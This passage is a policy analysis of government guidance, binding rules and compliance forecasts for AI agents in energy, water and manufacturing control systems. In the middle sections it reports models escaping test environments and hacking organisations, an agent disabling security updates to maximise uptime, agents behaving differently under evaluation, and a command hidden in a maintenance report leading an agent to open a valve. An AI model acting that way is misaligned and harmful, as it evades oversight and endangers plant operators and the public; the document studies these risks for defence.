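A small agency with generalist advisers can move its staff immediately when attackers turn from pipelines to water systems, and much of the most urgent advice, such as changing a default password, is the same in every sector. But Atkins and Lawson's interviews suggest that partnerships worked better where the agency had a long relationship with the sector. Generalists are likely to be at the greatest disadvantage when operators resist a change. Eighteen Japanese operators said they needed their existing connection, and an adviser who doesn't know how a pumping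 station works can't easily suggest another way to run it.

EPA and the Department of Energy could supply the missing knowledge for water and power, if their specialists have time. CISA involves the responsible agencies in its newest programme, which begins with talks at about 100 companies. In November, Starks (2026) reported in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* how the agency chose them. A government working group listed companies whose services matter most to the economy, public safety and defence. CISA compared the list with five to six years of intelligence on what foreign attackers seemed to value, and picked the companies that appeared in both. The talks include assessments of how a company would isolate its systems during an attack and recover afterwards.

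This is a reasonable way to use scarce staff if the aim is to prevent a national disaster. It will probably miss most small water utilities, including the kind that attackers hit in Minnesota in July 2026. A few may benefit indirectly, because Andersen said CISA would also talk to the suppliers a chosen company depends on, such as a port's energy and telecommunications providers.

Andersen also said he wanted to learn what works. CISA could find out with little extra effort by scanning the 100 companies, along with companies that narrowly missed selection, before the talks and again six months later. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October the agency also gave itself a year to review its services. The review would be a good time to compare personal calls with the general alerts CISA already sends, by choosing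 at random which owners of exposed controllers get a call first.

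## What does government guidance on AI agents ask of operators, and which parts are binding?

Government guidance asks operators to keep language models out of safety decisions, give AI agents as little access as possible, and have a person approve any action that could do serious harm. All of this guidance is voluntary. The binding rules for operators that use AI agents are mostly older computer security rules. They impose extensive requirements on the control rooms of large power companies, few on water utilities, and almost none on most factories.

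The gap matters because operators are deploying AI without waiting for rules. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it.

### The December 2025 principles

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the guidance written specifically for control systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its four principles are to understand how AI can fail, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build oversight and fallback into any system that uses AI.

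A table in the document sorts uses of AI by level of the Purdue Model. It puts small predictive models in controllers and operator screens, where they spot faults early. It lists language models and agents under the business networks at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. But the table describes typical practice and doesn't forbid other uses.

The firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because they can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means preventing the physical system from hurting people or damaging property. Operators have to decide which decisions this covers. For example, an agent that runs a water utility's pumps when electricity is cheapest may not seem to be making safety decisions, but it could leave the tank too low to fight a fire. For other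 decisions, the agencies advise operators to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, which is weaker than telling them to prevent it.

Much of the remaining advice is either specific enough for an inspector to check or so general that almost any operator could claim to follow it:

| Subject | Specific enough to check | Too general to check |
|---|---|---|
| What is installed | List every AI component and whatever relies on it | Understand the unique risks of AI |
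| Records | Log inputs and outputs, and give the AI an identity distinct from those of people and other machines | Explore tools that make AI decisions easier to understand |
| Network | Push data out of OT without giving the AI system a permanent way in | Add AI to a comprehensive security strategy |
| Suppliers | Obtain a list of each product's software components | Demand transparency |
| Failure | Set thresholds for going back to conventional control | Design safety procedures that account for AI |

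At the water tower, for example, an operator could let an agent schedule the pump but have the controller's old rule take over whenever the level drops below four metres. An inspector could test this by feeding the controller a false low reading, but judging whether four metres is the right threshold would take an engineer who knows the town's demand for water. Pipeline operators face a similar problem under TSA's outcome-based directives, but TSA has to approve their plans. Nobody approves a threshold that an operator sets because of voluntary guidance.

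The agencies also make their advice easier to use with a hypothetical example, in which a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company sets limits in advance, such as using no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and defines success as a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs. But this system only reads data and makes predictions, and the agencies give no matching example of an agent that takes actions.

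An operator will have trouble writing the principles into a purchase contract because, as the agencies acknowledge, current international AI standards are mostly for office IT. A buyer can specify an IEC 62443 security level for the server that runs an agent, but has no comparable scale for how reliably the agent behaves. The document is also written for operators with resources that small utilities lack, such as AI developers, cybersecurity teams and test equipment. Of the six companies named as contributors, only BP mainly operates industrial plants, while the others sell security or networking products.

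### The May 2026 guidance on agents

ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and four other agencies co-wrote, covers agents in much more detail. Its readers include critical infrastructure operators, but it is about IT environments and refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in OT. Those principles say little about agents, so neither document gives operators detailed guidance on connecting an agent to equipment such as a pump.

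The May guidance sorts the risks into five kinds:

- **Privilege.** An agent has more access than its task requires. In the agencies' example, an attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent gains the power to change contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration.** The system might check an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and go on relying on an outdated answer.
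- **Behaviour.** An agent reaches its goal in a way nobody intended. One that has to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure.** Agents pass work to each other, so one error can spread through all of them.
- **Accountability.** Several agents contribute to a decision, and the logs don't show which one got it wrong.

The uptime example should worry plant managers most, because availability comes first in a substation or a treatment plant. An agent given the plant's real priorities could delay updates to avoid downtime, as engineers do, but without their judgment about how long it is safe to wait.

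The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. They recommend starting small and widening an agent's access in stages as its behaviour proves reliable. They also suggest first asking whether the organisation needs the task, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

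Taken literally, the limit to low-risk tasks rules out an agent that controls a chlorine pump. But the same document explains how to handle high-stakes actions, by requiring agreement among several agents and then a person's approval. It also lets organisations classify their agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so each organisation decides what counts as low-risk. Power companies had a similar choice under the first NERC CIP standards, and most of those that answered NERC's survey named no critical assets.

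Several recommendations are precise enough to test. Under the guidance, organisations should keep a registry of their agents, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any unlisted agent. Agents should use only approved tools and should not be able to write to the logs that record what they do. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and a person should approve any high-impact action in advance. An inspector without AI training could test some of these controls by trying to connect an unregistered agent, or by trying to delete a log entry from a registered agent's account.

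Approval is hard to verify because a log can record that an engineer approved 300 changes during a shift, but not whether the engineer read them. The agencies recognise that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and also recommend automated monitoring. A small utility might then have a second agent check the first because that costs less than hiring someone.

Other recommendations, such as "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy", are general aspirations. A third group is specific, but operators can't carry out these recommendations themselves. A water utility can't train a model on examples of attacks or make an agent prove cryptographically that its code is unmodified. It can only ask for these things when it buys the product.

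The number of recommendations may be the biggest obstacle. The document lists more than 100 practices, about 60 of them in the parts meant mainly for vendors and for organisations that deploy and run agents, and it doesn't rank them. The notices that worked best on exposed equipment each described one fault and one repair. If CISA wanted small utilities to act on the May guidance, it could ask them for only the registry, the protected logs and human approval, and leave the rest to vendors.

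### When an agent does something nobody asked for

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the government's preferred term for AI (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The ten practices are voluntary and are written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents, which could include a utility.

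The practices cover five stages: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Many of the practices for the early stages would suit a plant. An agent should be able to reach only an approved list of network addresses, through a monitored gateway. There should be a quick way to stop the agent, and staff should rehearse using it. Security teams should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and configuration mistakes. This is stricter than what most plants assume about their own software, and it would rule out leaving a controller on its factory password on the grounds that only trusted systems can reach it.

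The agencies also define a new term, "control incident", for when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set for it. One of their examples is moving physical equipment without authorisation. If an attacker hides a command in a maintenance report and the agent obeys it by opening a valve, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. A utility may not know for days whether the agent was following an attacker's command, and it would have to shut the valve either way, so its incident plan should start with the same steps for both cases.

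Johnson reports that the agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors, to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project, and not to rely only on other AI systems to restrain an agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress that AI developers relied almost entirely on AI for such monitoring because there was too much data for people to read. That reason would be weaker for a utility with one agent taking a few hundred actions a day.

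Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave the organisations that agents attack dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair for infrastructure, since a water utility that has never bought an agent could still be attacked by someone else's. The practices do tell AI companies to set up reporting channels for affected outsiders and to coordinate with them. But the advice is voluntary, so a victim can't make an AI company follow it.

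CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) reports numerous incidents in which intruders used agents to automate parts of attacks on government bodies and infrastructure organisations. CISA "urges" operators to put fewer systems on the internet, install updates promptly, use login methods that resist phishing and restrict accounts to the access they need. It recommends these long-standing measures because, in its view, agents make attackers faster without changing their techniques or the flaws they exploit.

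NIST's advice for infrastructure is less complete. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile would adapt NIST's general framework for managing AI risks to these operators. Its separate Cyber AI Profile applies the NIST cybersecurity framework to AI in all kinds of organisations. In the preliminary draft, NIST asked reviewers how they expected the publication to influence their practices. NIST could learn from the answers what organisations intend to do, but it would have to ask again later to learn whether they did it.

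In May 2026, NIST staff were still outlining the problem of AI incidents in infrastructure. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides, quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response plans to minimize the harm a failure does to critical services.

### An agent in a power control centre

The NERC CIP standards have no chapter on AI, but they apply to any computer that could quickly harm the grid. Suppose a transmission company wants to use an agent in a control centre, and the standards rate that centre as high impact. The agent would read alarms and power flows, and change voltage settings without waiting for approval.

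Under CIP-002, the company first has to decide whether the agent's computer is covered. It is covered if its loss or misuse could affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A computer running an agent that can change voltage settings would almost certainly be covered.

If the language model runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor's computers would be choosing the settings, so they could be covered too, and the company could hardly show an auditor that a distant data centre meets every requirement. The Department of Energy's new guidance on cloud security for the energy sector doesn't appear to settle the question. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), a consultant's guide to it, describes the guidance as entirely voluntary and notes that it mentions NERC CIP only once. The company would probably have to run the model on its own hardware inside the control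 centre.

If it does so and the vendor maintains the software remotely, these duties follow:

| Standard | What the company must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004 (staff) | Train, check the background of and authorise everyone with access to the computer, including the vendor's staff | The agent isn't a person, so none of this applies to it |
| CIP-005 (network) | Control all connections into the protected network, and be able to see and cut off the vendor's sessions | The rule on two-step login covers people, not software talking to software |
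| CIP-007 (system security) | Log security events such as failed logins, and check for security updates every 35 days | It need not record why the agent made a change |
| CIP-008 (incidents) | Report a successful attack within an hour of identifying it | A mistake by the agent may not count as an attack |
| CIP-010 (changes) | Approve new software versions and test that they don't weaken security controls | It need not test whether the agent makes good decisions |
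| CIP-013 (suppliers) | Assess the security risks of the vendor and its product before buying | The assessment need not cover the agent's judgement |

CIP-010 also applies oddly to the agent's own actions. If the agent opened a new network port, it would change the computer's recorded configuration, so the company would have to authorise and document the change. CIP-010 would not apply if the agent lowered the voltage on a major line, because that would be an ordinary operating action.

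None of these standards requires a person to approve the agent's actions, although human approval is central to both guidance documents. The omission is deliberate, because control centres have long let software adjust generator output every few seconds to match demand, and no operator could approve each adjustment. But that software follows a fixed formula that engineers can test in advance, while a language model may respond differently to the same situation on different days.

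Other NERC standards provide some protection. They require certified people to staff the control positions and the company to keep the grid within its operating limits, whoever or whatever chooses the settings. A company whose agent pushed a line beyond its limits could therefore face a penalty for that, but not for ignoring the advice on registries, staged deployment or low-risk tasks.

The 15-minute test also gives the company a reason to choose a safer design, in which an agent on the office network would receive exported data and send recommendations to the people in the control room. That agent would probably fall outside most of the standards, and the December principles favour the same arrangement. In the early years of NERC CIP, utilities avoided the rules by unplugging useful equipment, but here the company could avoid most of them by following the advice. The safety benefit would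 shrink if staff came to accept every recommendation without checking it.

### The other sectors

The same agent would face far fewer rules in the control room of a small local electricity distributor, because NERC CIP excludes most distribution equipment. The operator of a critical pipeline would have to apply the access controls and monitoring in its TSA-approved plan to the agent.

The 2018 law requires larger drinking water systems to cover their automated systems in risk assessments. The deadlines for the latest five-year round passed between March 2025 and June 2026, so a utility that installs an agent now may not have to certify an assessment that covers it until 2030 or 2031. For a factory, the main constraint is likely to be the terms of its customer contracts.

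Operators in all these sectors may soon have to report cyber incidents under a law Congress passed in 2022. They would have 72 hours to report substantial incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule missed its September date as well, and Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported on 10 November that it was still awaiting White House review.

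The final wording will decide whether operators must report damage that an agent causes without an attacker. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a single incident can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. An incident involving an agent would add a dispute over whether it was a cyber incident.

### Laws written for AI

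The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must manage its risks, document it, and design it for logging and human oversight. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the system becomes dangerous, the operator must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

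It isn't clear which agents count as safety components. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. An agent that ran the pumps every day might not fit that description, but it could easily fit the Act's formal definition, which also includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

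An operator can also become a provider without intending to. If a utility gives a general-purpose agent a safety function at a treatment plant, and the agent was not sold for that use, the provider's much heavier duties pass to the utility. A utility that chose the agent because it was cheaper than a specialist product could then be responsible for the technical documentation.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date to 2 December 2027. Most systems already on the market by the start date are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, so the delay also exempts more systems. In the meantime, an operator covered by NIS2 still has to manage an agent's security risks as it would those of any other software.

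Montana went further than most US states with its Right to Compute Act of 2025, although the law's main purpose is to protect people's freedom to own and use computers. An organisation that lets a critical AI system control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take into account NIST's AI framework or another recognised one, and a plan written to meet federal requirements also counts. Operators must therefore consider voluntary guidance but need not follow it. The duty applies after the system is deployed and, like the 2018 water law, requires a document that may not make the plant safer. A 2024 California law instead requires the state's emergency services office to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure.

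Congress has not passed a comparable law. The bill that came closest to regulating operators was the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced with others in November 2023. It would have required companies that deploy "critical-impact" AI, including AI that directly manages critical infrastructure, to assess the risks and certify that they met federal standards. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but it went no further before that Congress ended. Later proposals have focused on the companies that develop the most advanced models.

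The bill relied on companies to certify themselves, and defence contractors' self-assessments suggest that such certificates can be far from accurate. An agent would be harder to certify than a contractor's network, because it can behave well in a test and differently in the plant. The agencies that wrote the May guidance warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation.

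## What does the record predict for AI agents in energy, water and manufacturing?

The record suggests that by the end of 2028 only a minority of operators will follow even the core of the AI guidance. Large power companies will probably follow it most closely, partly because older binding rules push them towards cautious designs. The forecast is rough because nobody appears to have measured compliance with the guidance, and the evidence on the closest past cases is a few dozen answers from power companies.

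### Where operators run agents

In surveys from 2026, the share of industrial organisations using AI agents ranges from 5% to 60%, and most of the sponsors sell to the people they surveyed. Takepoint Research ran one survey for the trade publication Industrial Cyber and two industrial security vendors, Nozomi Networks (2026) and BlastWave. The polling firm Sapio Research ran the surveys for Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) and the security vendor Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has…* (2026). The consulting firm Deloitte published its own figures, and so did the accounting firm Grant Thornton in *Manufacturing insights* (2026). S&P Global (2026) used its own research unit, 451 Research.

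| Sponsor | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nozomi Networks and partners | Industrial organisations | 5.0% run an agent in production for a security task, and 16.2% are testing one |
| S&P Global | IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies | 27% use agents across the organisation, and 33% in some departments |
| Deloitte | Energy, resources and industrial companies | 20% make at least moderate use of agents |
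| Cisco | More than 175 decision-makers at large utilities | 62% deploy AI of some kind at scale |
| Claroty | 2,000 business and technology leaders in 16 industries | 70% say their operational environments use AI of some kind |
| Grant Thornton | Manufacturers | 48% are still only piloting AI of some kind |

The Cisco, Claroty and Grant Thornton figures cover all AI, including small predictive models that warn of a worn bearing, so they are weak evidence about agents. Much of the gap between 5% and 60% comes from differences in the survey questions. In its *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), Takepoint Research asked about agents "for any OT security function", such as sorting alarms. S&P asked about whole organisations, where the most common general use of AI was summarising (78% of companies). A gas company whose only agent files invoices would count as an agent user in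 S&P's survey but not in Takepoint's.

None of the published results show how many operators let an agent change a physical process without a person's approval. The closest are S&P's, which show that about a quarter of the AI projects energy companies funded in the past year aimed for full autonomy, and another quarter were meant to act alone under predefined conditions. But companies considered only 37% of the year's projects successfully deployed and had terminated 34%. If the fully autonomous projects succeeded as often as the rest, about 9% of the year's projects would now run without a human step, and many of those would handle paperwork rather than equipment.

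The most common specialised uses at energy utilities were predicting equipment failures (75%) and forecasting demand (74%). Both only need to read data. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, says newer agents are beginning to recommend operational actions and, in some cases, start them. The IEEE Computer Society describes a slow progression from passive dashboards to autonomous control.

AI adoption varies more among factories. In another survey by Deloitte, 62% of manufacturers used AI in quality control and 57% in production. But the security consultancy TrustedSec cites an American analysis in which about 87% of manufacturing facilities had not meaningfully adopted AI. Both could be right if the companies in Deloitte's survey were larger or more interested in AI than average. Manufacturers expect AI use to grow well beyond either figure. In a study reported by Industrial Equipment News,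 74% expected agents to manage between 11% and 50% of routine production decisions by 2028, though only 21% said they were fully ready for AI.

Nobody seems to have surveyed small water utilities about their use of AI agents. Cisco's survey covered only firms with annual revenue above $100 million, which excludes almost all of them. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* describes agents as beginning to deliver value in operations, record-keeping and preserving staff knowledge, but a trade article can't show how many utilities use them. Utilities with no IT staff are unlikely to build agents, so most will probably get their first one inside a supplier's product.

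### Signs of compliance

No published survey appears to cover whether operators have read or follow the December 2025 or May 2026 guidance. Takepoint's questionnaire covered whether organisations had an AI policy for OT, had a protocol for human approval, and had prepared for the EU AI Act, NIST's AI framework or sector guidelines. It did not name CISA's guidance, and the sponsors' press release left out the answers to all three questions.

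The press release reported that 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety or continuity. An operator needs such a map before it can decide which actions a person must approve. The figure is hard to interpret because many respondents had no agents. More than half of the 21% that were testing or running agents would have a map if every organisation with one were in that group, but only about one in eight would if the maps were spread evenly across all respondents. Just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI from manipulation, but only 7.6% were very confident in their controls as a result of testing them.

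Manufacturers look no better prepared. Only 7% of those in Grant Thornton's survey had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident, and 12% were confident they would pass an independent audit of how they govern AI.

The December guidance also tells operators to plan for going back to conventional control when AI fails. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that every security chief who answered the 2026 SANS survey expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over its office systems. Of the 696 practitioners SANS surveyed, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know.

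Losing an agent should be easier to survive than losing the central control system, because the ordinary controls would still work. But a company that cut its night shift because an agent took over the work may no longer have people who can run the plant without it. Already, 68% of respondents to the SANS survey said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk.

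### Incidents so far

The agent incidents that CISA has reported at infrastructure organisations involved attackers' agents, not the operators' own. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) names four toolkits, including PentAGI and HexStrike, that help attackers work faster and in more ways. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that agents moved physical equipment within minutes in a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen.

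There appears to be no public report of an operator's own agent damaging equipment or cutting off a service in these three sectors. Perhaps few operators have connected agents to equipment, or perhaps such failures have happened and nobody recognised them. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, 30% of the cases that the industrial security company Dragos handled in 2025 began with a hunch, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data that would confirm an attack. An agent's mistake could be even harder to recognise, because the agent uses a valid account and sends permitted commands.

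In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own models had hacked real organisations, but nobody has published figures on whether operators changed how they use agents afterwards. CISA's alert on attackers' toolkits is days old, so it is too early to look for its effect.

### A starting range from Aurora and Stuxnet

Without direct measurements, a forecast has to start from how utilities responded to older advice. Boucher counted 7 of the 30 utilities that FERC staff interviewed (23%) as compliant after the Aurora advisory. After Stuxnet, the share of utilities that reported taking most or all of the voluntary measures ranged from 4 of 19 investor-owned companies (21%) to 5 of 8 federal ones (62.5%).

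A forecast might therefore fall between 21% and 62.5%, but we can't narrow that range using these cases. The samples are small. If FERC's 30 utilities were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 41%, and for the eight federal utilities it could be from 31% to 86%. Pooling the Stuxnet answers gives 13 of 36 (36%), but that average depends on how many utilities of each type happened to reply.

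The result also depends on how compliance is defined, and missing answers add more uncertainty. For example, the true Stuxnet compliance rate among investor-owned companies could have been anywhere from 9% to 67%.

All of these figures come from companies with engineers on staff and a regulator checking on them, so the figures probably overstate how much a small factory or water utility would act on similar advice.

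### Advice that costs a saving

Many operators buy AI to save labour. In Cisco's survey, 52% of utility decision-makers named productivity as a reason for their interest in AI and 39% named lower costs, compared with 23% who named meeting regulatory requirements. Requiring a person to approve an agent's high-impact actions reduces the labour saved. If a utility lets an agent run its pumps overnight so that nobody has to be on duty, requiring human approval means it has to pay for a night shift again.

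The Japanese phone calls about exposed devices allow a rough adjustment, because callers recommended both an easy measure and one that took away a convenience. Callers reached the responsible staff at 93 operators, of which 29 changed weak passwords and 11 restricted who could connect remotely, a ratio of 0.38. Another 12 planned to restrict connections. Scans confirmed about half of the plans that operators reported, so adding six of the 12 raises the ratio to 0.59.

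| Starting figure | Multiplied by 0.38 | Multiplied by 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, investor-owned (21%) | 8% | 12% |
| Aurora (23%) | 9% | 14% |
| Stuxnet, federal (62.5%) | 24% | 37% |

About 8% to 37% of operators might follow advice that requires them to give up a saving. This adjustment could lower the estimate too much, because the Aurora measures already included restricting remote access, so the starting figure reflects some of the same reluctance. It could also lower the estimate too little, because the Japanese operators got a personal call about their own device, while most operators will get the AI guidance as a document. Even CISA's volunteers, who had scan results as well as documents, barely reduced their use of remote desktop.

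### Defaults, speed and the missing scan

Another difference from the older cases, though harder to quantify, is that an operator may not know it has an agent. Utilities knew they owned relays, but in S&P's survey, 46% of energy companies had received AI as an upgrade or add-on to software they already used, and 45% had received it embedded in hardware. Nobody seems to have counted how often suppliers switch such features on by default. Where they do, the operator has to find the feature and turn it off to follow the advice.

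A plant's own staff can also introduce agents. TrustedSec describes a plant where engineers built a model that reduced downtime, but the company's security staff did not know that it existed or what it was allowed to recommend. An editorial brief by Industrial Cyber (2026) lists AI embedded by vendors and unapproved "shadow" AI among the things organisations have to manage. It also considers AI-generated alerts and recommendations a more immediate concern than autonomous control, since staff may act on them even though the AI has little information about the plant.

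It can easily become unclear who is responsible when autonomous AI produces an unintended result. In S&P's survey, 36% of energy companies mainly hold their internal technical team responsible, 26% the vendor, and 24% several teams together. A vendor may disagree that it is responsible, as web hosting companies did when researchers reported flaws in their customers' sites.

Agents also change faster than relays. A utility that protected a relay in 2007 could expect the same relay to be there in 2013. Energy companies expect the share of companies with agents across the whole organisation to grow from 27% to 38% within a year, and a supplier's update can change how an existing agent behaves without the operator doing anything. The government published three documents relevant to agents between December 2025 and October 2026. A small operator that wrote a procedure after the first would have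 had to revise it twice, and a survey of compliance could be out of date by the time it was published.

Finally, nobody can scan for agents as Censys scans for exposed controllers. An agent usually makes outgoing connections, often to a cloud service, and from outside these can look like traffic from ordinary office software. Operators may not see the agents either, since Dragos reports that fewer than 10% of OT networks have any network monitoring. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring it, though he runs Dragos, which sells monitoring. The gap matters because notices about a specific fault in an operator's own equipment have the best record of changing practice, and nobody can send one about an agent they can't see. Suppliers are the exception, because many will know which customers have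 an agent switched on and what it can do.

### Forecasts for four groups

These forecasts cover only operators with an agent that can change equipment or advise the people who do. An operator counts as following the May 2026 guidance if an inspector would find three of its measures in place: a complete list of the operator's agents, logs that the agents can't alter, and a person's approval before any high-impact action. By the end of 2028, operators will have had the guidance for about two and a half years, as long as utilities had had the Stuxnet advice when Markey and Waxman surveyed them.

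| Operators | Share with all three measures at the end of 2028 | Confidence | What would refute the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power companies | 20–55% | Medium | Interviews like FERC's in 2008 find under 10% or over 70% |
| Small water utilities | Under 10% | Fairly high | Inspectors visit a random sample and find over 20% |
| Factories with demanding customers | 10–35% | Low | Outside assessors find under 5% or over 50% |
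| Other factories | Under 10% | Medium | Visits to a random sample find over 20% |

The range for large power companies depends on where they put the agent. Inside a high-voltage control centre, NERC CIP covers logging but not human approval. On the office network, a person always takes the final step, but the list and the protected logs are voluntary.

This estimate assumes that three quarters of companies choose the office network because it avoids most of the audits. They can list their agents and protect logs without losing much of that saving, so the unadjusted range of 21% to 62.5% applies to them. Of the other quarter, it assumes that 85% meet the logging rules, in line with what utilities reported for the mandatory Stuxnet measures, and that 8% to 37% of those add human approval. Combining the two groups gives 18% to 55% of companies adopting all three measures. Under the same assumptions,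 about 80% would have human approval, the most important of the three. That 80% depends almost entirely on the guess that three quarters will choose the office network.

Rules may also reduce the damage when an agent fails. If agents follow the pattern that SANS (2025) found for cyber incidents, power companies will have about as many agent failures as factories but smaller losses. This is a low-confidence prediction because regulated sites differ from others in more than their rules.

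**Small water utilities** will probably fall below the 8% at the bottom of the adjusted range, which came from much better-staffed companies. Most of their agents will arrive in suppliers' products, so the utilities would need the suppliers' help even to list them all. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, made 18 recommendations after roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It calls for better cybersecurity funding for operators with few resources, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. New funding could raise the forecast if utilities could spend it on staff, but Congress and the administration would have to act on the recommendations, and small utilities have waited years for earlier grants.

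For **factories with demanding customers**, the closest precedent is defence contracting, where a vendor's assessments found that contractors met an average of 39% of the security requirements, and large contractors nearly 60%. If a factory had a 39% chance of meeting each of the three measures independently, only 6% of factories would meet all three. At 60%, the share would be 22%. Companies that meet one requirement are more likely to meet the others, so the real share should be higher, and the estimate of 10–35% allows for that.

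Confidence in this forecast is low because few customers' contracts seem to mention agents yet. Buyers may even push in the other direction, since 71% of respondents in Claroty's survey said AI was a baseline requirement when they bought cybersecurity products. The forecast would be too low if large buyers added the three measures to their contracts and sent their own assessors. If they only asked suppliers to certify themselves, many more than 35% would probably claim to comply, but an inspector would find that fewer did.

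**Other factories** have no customer or regulator asking about agents. The nearest indicator is Grant Thornton's sample, in which 7% had a tested incident plan and 12% were confident of passing an audit. That sample presumably includes companies with demanding customers, so the figures may be lower for these factories. Some will put a person in charge of an agent because a mistake would ruin a batch, but they are unlikely to keep a complete list of agents or protected logs if nobody asks for them.

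### The case for expecting better

Plant engineers have good reasons to keep unpredictable software away from machinery, and the evidence on agents is consistent with caution. Only 5% of Takepoint's respondents ran an agent in production for a security task, and 41% of the utility decision-makers in Cisco's survey named cybersecurity concerns as one of the biggest obstacles to AI. The guidance first advises operators to ask whether the plant needs AI at all, so an operator that reads it and decides against an agent has followed that advice. This success would not appear in the forecasts, which cover only operators that deployed agents.

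In a brief for another article, Industrial Cyber's *SME Questionnaire Form* attributes slow adoption to old equipment and poor data rather than reluctance. If that is right, the record is less reassuring, because the apparent caution will fade as companies replace their control systems. New plants with modern networks offer a test. Cautious owners would keep agents away from the controllers there too, while owners held back only by old equipment would connect agents to those controllers first.

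A stronger objection is that suppliers could build the advice into their products. If the manufacturer of a popular pump controller required a person's approval for any large change, thousands of utilities would follow that part of the guidance without reading it. Defaults can spread safe practices as well as risky ones, so a safe default could make the forecast for small water utilities far too low. Water Online reports that governance now happens in the layer that controls an AI model's access to a utility's systems, where such a default would belong. In 2024, the manufacturer of the exposed water system screens similarly helped their owners secure them.

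Suppliers' incentives are mixed, however, because customers pay for saved labour. Cisco, which sells the networks that industrial AI runs on, tells utilities that expanding their use of AI requires letting machines act on each other's decisions without waiting for a person. A supplier whose product required human approval by default might lose sales to one whose product didn't, unless large buyers or regulators asked every supplier for the same default. Counting how many leading products ship with approval switched on would show which default suppliers are choosing, and would be much easier than inspecting utilities.

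Defenders of voluntary guidance can also argue that binding rules would come too early. A rule written in 2026 might require a person to approve every action, and by 2028 engineers might have found that a well-designed automatic limit catches more mistakes than a tired person. Agencies can revise guidance within months, but NERC's outdated password rule shows how long a mistake in a binding rule can last.

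This is a good argument against detailed rules on how to supervise an agent. It is a much weaker argument against requiring operators to list their agents and report serious failures, because those requirements would still make sense if the technology changed. They would also produce the data needed to check the forecasts. Operators would still have some compliance costs, and a badly drafted definition of "agent" could cover ordinary control software that has run safely for decades.
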